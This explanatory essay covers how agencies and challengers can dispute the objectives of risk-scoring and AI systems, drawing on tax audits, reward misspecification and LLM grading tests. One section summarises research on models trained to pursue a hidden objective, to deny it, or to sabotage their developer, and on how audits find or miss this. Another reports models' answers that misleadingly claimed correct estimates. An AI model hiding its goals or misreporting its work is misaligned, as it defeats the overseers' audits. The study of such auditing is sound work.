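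Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the loss function is well behaved and people's data change only slightly when the model changes. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that ordinary learning algorithms can reach stability under much looser conditions. An agency should get little credit for stability if it is that easy to achieve.

Accuracy after launch can mislead as well. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a hospital that reserves radiotherapy for cancer patients with the longest predicted survival. Those patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to the treatment. Patients denied radiotherapy die sooner, as predicted, so the model appears as accurate as before or more so. The opposite can happen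 in a benefit office, where a model will seem less accurate if letters to high-risk claimants prevent the errors it predicted.

The office therefore needs a comparison with households it does not score. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems via Causal Domain Shift* (2024) points out that Perdomo and colleagues' framework omits the case in which nobody deploys the model, so it cannot define the effect of deployment. Leaving a random group of households unscored for a year would provide that case.

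### The price of keeping some selection random

Tax offices often run random audits for measurement and targeted audits for revenue as separate programmes. Henderson and colleagues combined them in a method called Adaptive Bin Sampling. For a budget of *K* audits a year, it works as follows:

1. Train a model on past audits to predict how much unpaid tax each return would yield.
2. Audit a small number of returns with the highest predictions.
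3. Convert the other predictions into weights that rise with the prediction. A setting, *α*, determines how steeply they rise.
4. Sort the returns into groups with similar weights.
5. Draw a group, with a probability proportional to its average weight, then draw a return at random from that group. Repeat until the budget runs out.
6. Estimate the average unpaid tax, counting each result in inverse proportion to its chance of selection.
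7. Add the results to the training data and start again.

Step 6 makes the estimate unbiased. Suppose an office has 100 risky files with an average error of 1,000 euros and 900 ordinary files with an average error of 100 euros, so the true average is 190 euros. It checks 50 risky files and 45 ordinary ones. A plain average of the results is 574 euros, far too high. Each risky file had a 50% chance of selection and each ordinary file 5%, so a checked risky file should count as two files and a checked ordinary file as 20. The weighted total is then 190,000 euros, or 190 euros per file.

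Henderson and colleagues tested the method on the IRS's random audits from 2006 to 2014, with 600 selections a year. They repeated the test on 20 different subsets of the data.

| Method | Unpaid tax found | Average error of the estimate | Spread of the estimate | Audits finding under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, more revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
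| Adaptive Bin Sampling, steadier estimate | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Random only | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Keeping some selection random cost $2.1 million with the first setting and $3.1 million with the second, or about 5% and 7% of the revenue. The confidence intervals overlap, so the real cost could be close to zero. Selecting everyone at random cost 71% of the revenue.

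Adaptive Bin Sampling is right on average, but its drawback is that a single estimate can easily be a quarter too high or too low, and will often be further from the true value than the biased estimate in the first row. Averaging estimates from several years would reduce this noise, but it would not remove the bias in the first-row estimate.

The algorithm maximises whatever its builders reward, in this case unpaid tax, so it can't settle a dispute about the objective. The audit results can still inform that dispute if the office has recorded each file's chance of selection. Anyone with access to them can then use those chances to weight the results and estimate total underpayments, or errors in a particular group, provided the audits recorded that information.

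Random audits are easy to cut when budgets shrink. GAO reports that the IRS's programme covered about 45,000 returns for 2001, 14,200 for 2015 and 4,000 for 2021. Only 1,500 of the 2021 returns came from the sample meant to represent all taxpayers. The number of sampled returns claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit fell from over 2,500 a year to under 500. In a simple random sample, that drop would widen the margin of error for a mistake found on 20% of returns from 1.6 to 3.5 percentage points, making it harder to check whether a reform had narrowed the racial gap in audits.

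### Freezing the model or retraining it

An agency can avoid the feedback loop by freezing its model for several years, as Cnaf has done in France. A challenger can then compare one year with the next, knowing that the model was the same. But wages and benefit rules still change, and people who have found a way to lower their scores can keep doing so until the next version.

Regular retraining keeps the model up to date, but each new version can change who gets checked without anyone announcing it. The choice of data matters more than the frequency. Retraining even once on only the cases that the model selected risks reinforcing its existing selection patterns. An agency can avoid this, even if it retrains every year, by using random checks or by weighting each check to correct for its chance of selection.

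A reasonable compromise is to freeze the live model between reviews and retrain a copy each year, without using the copy to select households. If the copy would choose a third of the households differently, the office should bring the review forward. If it would choose nearly the same ones, the live model is up to date, though its target may still be wrong.

The office should also keep the previous method running until it has compared it with the new one. The IRS stopped using its traditional sampling method after tax year 2019, before it had evaluated the AI method, although it could still bring the old one back. GAO also found that IRS documents did not explain how or when staff should update the new models.

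### A monitoring plan

The following plan is for a benefit office that makes 10,000 checks a year. The office should adopt it before the revised model goes live, while nobody knows which results will be embarrassing.

| Item | What the office commits to | What should reopen the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits | Draw 1,000 of the checks at random | Total error has not fallen after two years |
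| Outcomes by group | Publish the checks, finds per check and needless checks for each group | One group's checks find errors much less often than another's |
| Errors in both directions | Publish the euros overpaid and underpaid, in selected and random files | Selected files contain no more underpayment than random ones |
| Review date | Decide within 18 months whether to keep the target | The date arrives |
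| Named person | Give one official the power to change the target and the money to test another | The users' panel asks in writing |

With 1,000 random files and an error rate of 18%, the margin of error is about 2.4 percentage points. For a group that makes up 16% of claimants, it is about six points, so the office should pool three years of results before drawing conclusions about small differences. The office should also keep the procedure light for people it checks at random, for example by searching existing records before requesting any documents.

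IRS officials told GAO that they had not committed to an evaluation framework because they wanted to be able to consider unforeseen information. That is a fair concern, but an office can set its triggers in advance and still depart from them if it has to publish its reasons. If the office has made no decision by the review date, it should stop using the model to select cases until it does. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) argues that the right response to performative predictions is continuous institutional engagement rather than a search for equilibrium, and such a deadline makes that engagement harder to postpone.

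Of the plan's requirements, the named person is the easiest for agencies to meet only on paper. The IRS assigns each use of AI an "owner", a leader responsible for its operation and results. But GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that over a quarter of the 126 uses in the agency's inventory had no stated benefit, which leaves their owners with little to answer for. The IRS's research unit also lost 63 employees who had worked on AI. The plan should therefore name a post and a deputy as well as a person, and the post should not belong to a manager whose results depend on the money recovered.

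## When the objective is learned and not written down

An official cannot always look up a learned objective and change it, although a monitoring plan assumes this is possible. The table shows how the written and learned parts can differ in three kinds of system.

| System | What somebody wrote down | What training adds | How the two can differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | The prediction target | The facts that stand in for the target | The model relies on a shortcut |
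| Agent trained by reinforcement learning | The reward | A way of earning it | The reward pays for the wrong thing, or the agent learns another goal that earned the same reward |
| Language model | The instructions | What the words mean in practice | The grades depend on something the instructions don't mention |

All three are partly written down, so a challenger should first work out whether the written or the learned part is causing the harm.

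### Where supervisors use language models

The clearest official evidence comes from finance. Prenio (2025), in *Starting with the basics*, surveyed 42 financial authorities for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) between January and March 2025. Thirty-two were experimenting with, developing or using generative AI in supervision, including 12 that already used it. Most of the tools in use drafted, edited, summarised or translated documents. Only one authority had a tool that staff needed to complete a supervisory process.

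A few tools come much closer to choosing whom to check. One authority receives long compliance reports on payment firms from the firms' external auditors, in no consistent format. It built an application that uses a language model to summarise each report and grade the firm's compliance with the rules. Staff use the results to help decide which firms to examine next and which should face enforcement action. Another authority was developing a tool to read board minutes, measure how far each director dominates the discussion and assess the firm's reputational risk.

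Supervisors have adopted AI quickly since then. Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* (2026) found that the share of supervisory institutions using AI rose from 24.2% to more than 75% in a year, although only 35 institutions supplied data. The figure covers every kind of AI, and the most common use was summarising. Few authorities seem to use generative AI widely, and S&P Global, citing the Cambridge SupTech Lab, puts the share at 2%.

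Supervisors may next use AI to rank issues for review. BIS's *Supervisory screening with large language models* (2026) describes a procedure that compares bank prospectuses with capital rules and ranks the possible divergences for supervisors to consider. In a test on anonymised documents from Credit Suisse and Yes Bank, the procedure found differences that later mattered in disputes over investors' losses.

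### A classifier's shortcut

Suppose a labour inspectorate trains a model to predict whether a firm underpays its workers. Its records cover 1,000 inspections. Of the 200 firms that filed their wage reports on paper, 160 had underpaid, compared with 40 of the 800 that filed online. A model that flagged every paper filer and no online filers would be right about 92% of these firms.

Then the inspectorate stops accepting paper filings. The same 200 firms keep underpaying, and the model flags none of them. The written target has not changed and may be sensible, but the model had learned to flag firms that filed on paper. The 40 honest firms that filed on paper had good grounds to complain even while this shortcut worked.

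These firms and the workers should ask the inspectorate to copy a set of files, change only the filing method and compare the scores. Asking for a new target would not help them. If the scores differ, the inspectorate has to explain why filing on paper should affect the score. It may have an answer, since paper filing could be a useful sign of underpayment without causing it, but it would also have to explain what happens when that sign disappears.

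### Rewards and the goals agents learn

In reinforcement learning, software called an agent tries out actions and receives a number, the reward, for the results. Training looks for a way of choosing actions that makes the expected total as large as possible:

E[*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ],

where *r*₁ is the reward after the first action, and so on. The adaptive method that Henderson and colleagues tested on tax audits is a simple relative, because it learns from each year's results which returns to audit next.

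The builders write the reward and can get it wrong, which researchers call reward misspecification. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes a traffic simulation in which the aim was short journeys but the reward was based on average speed. Larger models learned to hold a car on the slip road, so traffic on the main road kept moving fast while the waiting car never arrived. A benefit office that rewarded an agent for every case it closed could have the same problem. If a fourth demand for documents makes most claimants give up, the agent can close most cases by sending one, whether or not the claimants are entitled to the money. A challenger who obtains the reward's definition can contest it directly, for example by asking the office to stop counting withdrawn claims as closed.

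An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a video game that rewarded them for reaching a coin, which was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin after training, the agents often ran past it to the end. Reaching the coin and running to the end had earned the same reward during training, so nothing in training could distinguish the two goals.

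Suppose a benefit office rewards an agent for each error it corrects, whether an overpayment or an underpayment, and all the errors in the training data happen to be in files more than five years old. The agent may learn to open old files instead of looking for errors. A claimants' group that asks to see the reward formula will find no reason to dispute it. The group should instead ask for a test in which the two goals conflict, using some old files without errors and some newer files with errors.

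Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, often with a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers human raters would prefer. A language model can therefore have both problems before an agency gives it any instructions.

### Instructions in plain words

Suppose a supervisor tells a language model to grade payment firms from 1 (poor) to 5 (good) and to give most weight to the safety of customers' money. Anyone can read and dispute that instruction. To test whether the model follows it, the supervisor writes four versions of one compliance report, varying only the problem it describes and how well it is written, and has the model grade each version 20 times.

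| Average grade | Polished report | Plain report |
|---|---|---|
| Late paperwork | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Customers' money at risk | 3.5 | 1.5 |

Putting customers' money at risk lowers the grade by one point, while plain writing lowers it by two, so a firm that endangers its customers' money but can afford a good writer gets a better grade than a small firm that is late with a form. Raters may have preferred well-written answers when the developer trained the model, or there may be another reason. The small firm doesn't need to know the reason, because the table is enough to show that the grades don't follow the instructions.

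The technical file that the EU's AI Act will require would contain the instructions but probably not the preference for polish, because nobody designed it. Yeung's definition of algorithmic regulation depends on a goal fixed in advance, so it only partly fits such a system. Morozov's complaint that the goal is settled before the public can discuss it still applies, although the people who settle it may now include raters with no knowledge of the agency.

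### When a language model writes the classifier

Agencies may also use language models to build ordinary risk models. The target is then in the code, where anyone with access can read it, but perhaps no official chose it. In an Anthropic study, 92% of expert analysts selected the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly instructed to favour. Zhang and Coston (2026) cite that result in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* as one reason to test whether language models choose targets well.

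They studied a common mistake that arises when an agency's past decisions have changed the outcomes in its records. Suppose a child-welfare agency investigated 80% of the reports about one group of families and 20% of those about another. The agency then compares how often each group was reported again within six months.

| | Share investigated | New reports after an investigation | New reports without one | New reports overall |
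|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 80% | 10% | 50% | 18% |
| Second group | 20% | 10% | 20% | 18% |

A model trained on everyone's recorded outcomes would predict an 18% risk for both groups. But staff who are deciding whether to investigate need to know the risk if they don't. If the families the agency didn't investigate were otherwise similar to those it did, that risk is 50% in the first group and 20% in the second.

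Zhang and Coston asked 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code for three tasks of this kind: predicting new reports about children, patients' health-care costs, and jobseekers' earnings. In each case, the right target was the outcome without the intervention (an investigation, extra care or job training). Each request contained a task description, an explanation of each column and ten sample rows. The researchers wrote seven versions of the guidance and sent each one 30 times per model and dataset. They used two datasets for child welfare and one for each of the other tasks, which gave 9,240 answers in total.

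The researchers accepted code that trained only on people who had received no intervention, whether or not it weighted them to represent everyone. They also accepted code that used the intervention as an input and set it to "none" when predicting. Another language model scored the answers. In the main check on the newer models, its scores for the code matched one researcher's in 104 of 105 cases.

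| Guidance in the request | Models | Child welfare | Health care | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Six older | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| None | Five newer | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| How the decision affects outcomes, in plain words | Six older | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| How the decision affects outcomes, in plain words | Five newer | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Exact target, assumption and procedure | Six older | 99% | 100% | 99% |
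| Exact target, assumption and procedure | Five newer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without guidance, even the newer models usually chose the wrong target for child welfare and health care. Zhang and Coston suspect that the employment results were better because that dataset is famous among researchers who study this problem. A plain description of the situation was enough to correct the newer models, so an official who understands how the agency's decisions shape its records can prevent the mistake with a few sentences.

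The models often mentioned the problem without fixing it, as in 86 of the newer models' 150 child-welfare answers produced without guidance. Of those 86, 63 included an explicit warning that the code did not estimate the risk without intervention. A challenger should request the whole exchange with the language model as well as the final code, because the agency may have received a written warning that its target was wrong and used the code anyway. When the request explained how decisions affect outcomes, 8.1% of the older models' answers misleadingly claimed to estimate the right quantity. In nearly all of those answers, the claim was misleading because the code did not estimate that quantity. The figure for the newer models was 0.15%.

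Correct code also depends on the assumption that the recorded facts capture whatever made officials intervene in some cases and not others. Inspectors often act on impressions they never record, so this assumption can easily be false. When the request was to train only on people who had not received the intervention, and did not mention the assumption, any assumption of this kind appeared in just 2.4% of the older models' correct answers and 21.1% of the newer models'.

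The study covers only one kind of mistake. An answer could pass the health-care task even if it predicted costs, the proxy that understated Black patients' needs in the study by Obermeyer and colleagues. The child-welfare and health records were synthetic, nobody ran the code, and the models received a single request with no follow-up questions. In a real agency, a colleague might catch the error or, as the Anthropic result suggests, defer to the software. In 44 child-welfare answers, 43 of them from GPT-5.6 Sol, the older models declined to score individual children.

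### Looking for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether outsiders can discover what a language model has learned to pursue. They first trained a model on invented documents about supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model also exploited flaws it had encountered only in the documents, which suggested that it had learned the general aim of getting high scores from the reward model. They also trained it not to reveal this aim.

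Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had its weights and training data found the objective. They searched the training data, analysed the model's internal activity and used prompts designed to expose the objective. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

One team's failure is weak evidence that queries cannot work. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) ran a much larger test on 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and to deny it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone, and in 58% when it also had a tool that generated many fragments of text for the model to continue outside the usual chat format.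 Tools that read the model's internal activity were less effective than this text-continuation tool, so more access did not automatically produce better audits.

The 35.5% comes from a more lenient test than a claimant would face, because the agent could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate ranged from 22.2% for the hardest models to 51.3% for the easiest, depending on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. But the investigating agent was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might do better.

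Developers have had some success with their own models. In 2025 Anthropic reported that an automated agent had found seven of ten behaviours planted in test models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with such an agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The sabotaging models had not learned to hide what they were doing, which made them easier to catch.

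### What queries can and cannot show

A claimant rarely faces a model trained to deceive, and queries can reveal a great deal about an ordinary risk model. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained models on the records of stroke patients and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. Some copies, for instance, lowered a predicted risk of 20% to about 8% for patients in a particular group. GPT-6 Astra, which could only submit invented patients and read the predictions, found the flaw in 69 of 72 attempts and almost always listed it first. An audit usually took about 15 minutes.

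It also raised many false or trivial alarms. Of the reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of these described something real but small, while 15% of all checkable reports described something not found in the model. It reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits of models without a planted flaw. A claimants' group that sent an agency such a list without checking it would soon lose credibility. The prompt had also named the three kinds of flaw to look for, and a simple script written for those three found all 24 planted flaws. An earlier study by the same two researchers, *Computation, not weight access* (2026), points out that an audit by queries does not require the vendor to disclose its weights. That removes one common reason for refusing an audit.

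A group can also measure unequal treatment with queries alone, if it makes enough of them. If it tests 50 invented households of each of two kinds, the margin of error for the difference in how often the system flags them can be as large as 20 percentage points. With 1,250 of each kind, it is at most four points. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested this on small classifiers and found that more queries and computing power mattered more than access to the models' internals. The group would still need totals from the agency to learn how many real households it flags.

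The greatest weakness of queries is that the auditor has to trust the answers. Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer that sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. A detector that saw only yes-or-no predictions noticed this no better than chance, with an accuracy of 0.5, where 1 is perfect. Raw scores and access to the models' internal calculations raised its accuracy only to roughly 0.7 on average. A claimants' group should therefore submit some real cases whose scores it already knows from disclosed files. If the test version gives different scores, it is not the version that made the decisions, or something else has changed.

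If the agency says it uses a model that anyone can download, outsiders can also test that claim. *Betting against the simulator* (2026) describes an auditor who sends the same prompt to the official service and to a local copy, and bets imaginary money that the replies will differ in a particular way. If both are the same model, the auditor should gain nothing on average, and the chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20 is at most 5%. An auditor who reaches that multiple has good evidence that the service is running something else.

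Asking the system for its reasons is less reliable. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, trained a medical language model to take shortcuts based on a patient's sex, age or race, such as choosing a lower dose for Asian patients. An auditing agent was much better at naming the bias when the model mentioned it in its reasoning (correlation 0.79). Some models took the shortcut without mentioning it in their reasons. A claimant who receives a plausible written explanation should still ask what happens to the decision when only the suspected fact changes.

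Most claimants can't do any of this, because they receive one letter about one decision. Representatives should ask the agency for a test version that accepts invented files and returns scores. Even then, queries, like explanations of single decisions, show only what the system responds to and not what it was built to find.

### What people can still dispute

Several choices remain open to challenge even if nobody can state the full objective.

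| What to dispute | Who controls it | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The agency | What exactly does the system have to look for, and in which direction? |
| Training examples | The agency or its contractor | Who judged the past cases, and did they include people who were owed money? |
| Raters' guidelines | The developer | Which answers did the raters have to prefer? |
| The developer's published behaviour rules | The developer | Can the agency's instructions override them? |
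| Acceptance tests | The agency | Which mistakes would have made the system fail? |
| The decision to deploy | The agency's head or a minister | What would the agency do without the system? |

The instructions are the easiest to change, since an official can rewrite them in an afternoon. But a new sentence may barely change the grades, as the example of the payment firms suggests, so the agency should publish test results from before and after the change.

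Training examples matter most when an agency has adapted a model to its own past decisions. Outsiders may eventually be able to check which documents a developer used. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that needs only queries to the model, but the service must reveal the probability of each word, or part of a word, in a text. To check the examples used to adapt an existing model, the auditor must also query the original model. An agency could make this audit unnecessary by disclosing which examples it used.

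The agency has less control over raters' guidelines and the developer's general rules, and a benefit office is a small customer for a large AI company. The agency can still choose another supplier or refuse to use a model whose developer will not answer questions.

The acceptance test is the closest thing such a system has to a written objective. Suppose an agency accepts a grading tool because it agreed with experienced inspectors on 180 of 200 old reports. The agency has then made agreement with its inspectors the standard, whatever instructions the tool was given, and the tool will score well for copying any habit the inspectors shared. A trade association or a users' panel could ask the agency to add 50 reports from small firms, graded by independent experts, and to limit how far polished writing may change a grade. The agency should repeat the test whenever the developer releases a new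 version of the model, because the new version may apply the same instructions differently.

### Reward Reports

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document to track these choices. A Reward Report records what the builders want the system to optimise and why, how they measure success, which failures they expect, who is affected, and how people can seek redress. Unlike most documentation for AI models, it is meant to change. The builders add a dated entry each time they alter the system or learn something from its use. The paper's worked examples include one for Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3.

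The dated entries would be very useful to a challenger. If Cnaf had kept such a report, somebody would have had to explain each year why the 600-euro threshold should stay the same while benefits rose. A record of expected failures would also help, because an agency that predicted a problem and did nothing will find it hard to defend itself when the problem occurs.

But the builders write the report, and they can record only what they intended and what they noticed. They would not have recorded the preference for polished writing unless somebody had tested for it. Listing the people affected also doesn't give them any power. An agency could add a section where objectors write their own entries, with the agency's reply to each one and the date of the next review.

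### Public input into model rules

AI companies have asked members of the public what rules their models should follow. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic trained a model on the resulting principles, which overlapped by roughly half with the company's own. The model performed about as well as one trained on the company's principles and showed less social bias in tests.

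In August 2025, OpenAI published a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world. The company compared their preferences among chatbot answers with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The participants mostly agreed with the existing rules. Where they disagreed, OpenAI adopted some changes and left others out.

Both experiments show that a company can turn public views into changes to a model or its rules, which was not obvious beforehand. But they give supervised people very little say. The participants represented the general public, so if 2% of adults run firms that an agency inspects, a sample of 1,000 will include about 20 of them. The participants considered how a general chatbot should behave, and a principle such as "be fair" does not determine whether late paperwork should lower a payment firm's rating by one grade or two. The companies also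 kept the final decision. Even a users' panel of a dozen people would have more influence over who gets checked if it could add cases to an agency's acceptance test.

### Disputing behaviour without knowing the aim

Some people would conclude that learned objectives cannot be contested. Nobody can ask for 1,000 euros instead of 600 if there is no figure to change, and the auditing games suggest that a determined search can miss a model's objective. Tests cannot completely establish the objective either, because two different goals may produce the same behaviour in every test and different behaviour later, as they did in the video game. Access to a model's internals helps only partly. Detectors that Goyal and colleagues trained to recognise one kind of lie by language models were almost perfect on that kind (0.99 on the same scale) but much weaker on others (0.67).

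The opposing view is that people can test and dispute what a system does without knowing its aim. The kinds of evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues accept for overturning a single decision do not require knowing how the model was trained. If a language model scores the same compliance report 2 on one run and 4 on the next, the firm has a good reason to object to the 2. A discrimination claim can likewise start from unequal selection rates.

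Behaviour can help to identify the objective. Researchers inferred from the IRS's audits that the agency was probably looking for overclaimed credits, and the same approach could work for a learned objective. If an inspectorate says that its language model ranks firms by danger to workers, a union can compare dangerous firms that file their paperwork on time with safer firms that file late, and see which the model ranks higher.

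The second view is much more convincing for systems that repeat one narrow task, such as ranking firms or benefit files. The agency can run last year's cases through the system, compare the results with what several possible objectives would produce, and repeat the test after every change. The first view is stronger for agents that choose their own actions in new situations, because last year's cases are a poor guide to what they will do next. It also has some force in court, where a claim that an agency used its powers for an unlawful purpose may fail if nobody can prove what the purpose was.

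A challenger can win the argument about how a system behaves and still get no remedy. Cnaf could change its target by relabelling its cases and refitting a small model, but an agency that rents a language model may be able to change only the instructions and hope that the grades change as intended. If repeated tests show that they don't, the challenger should ask the agency to withdraw the system rather than improve its objective.
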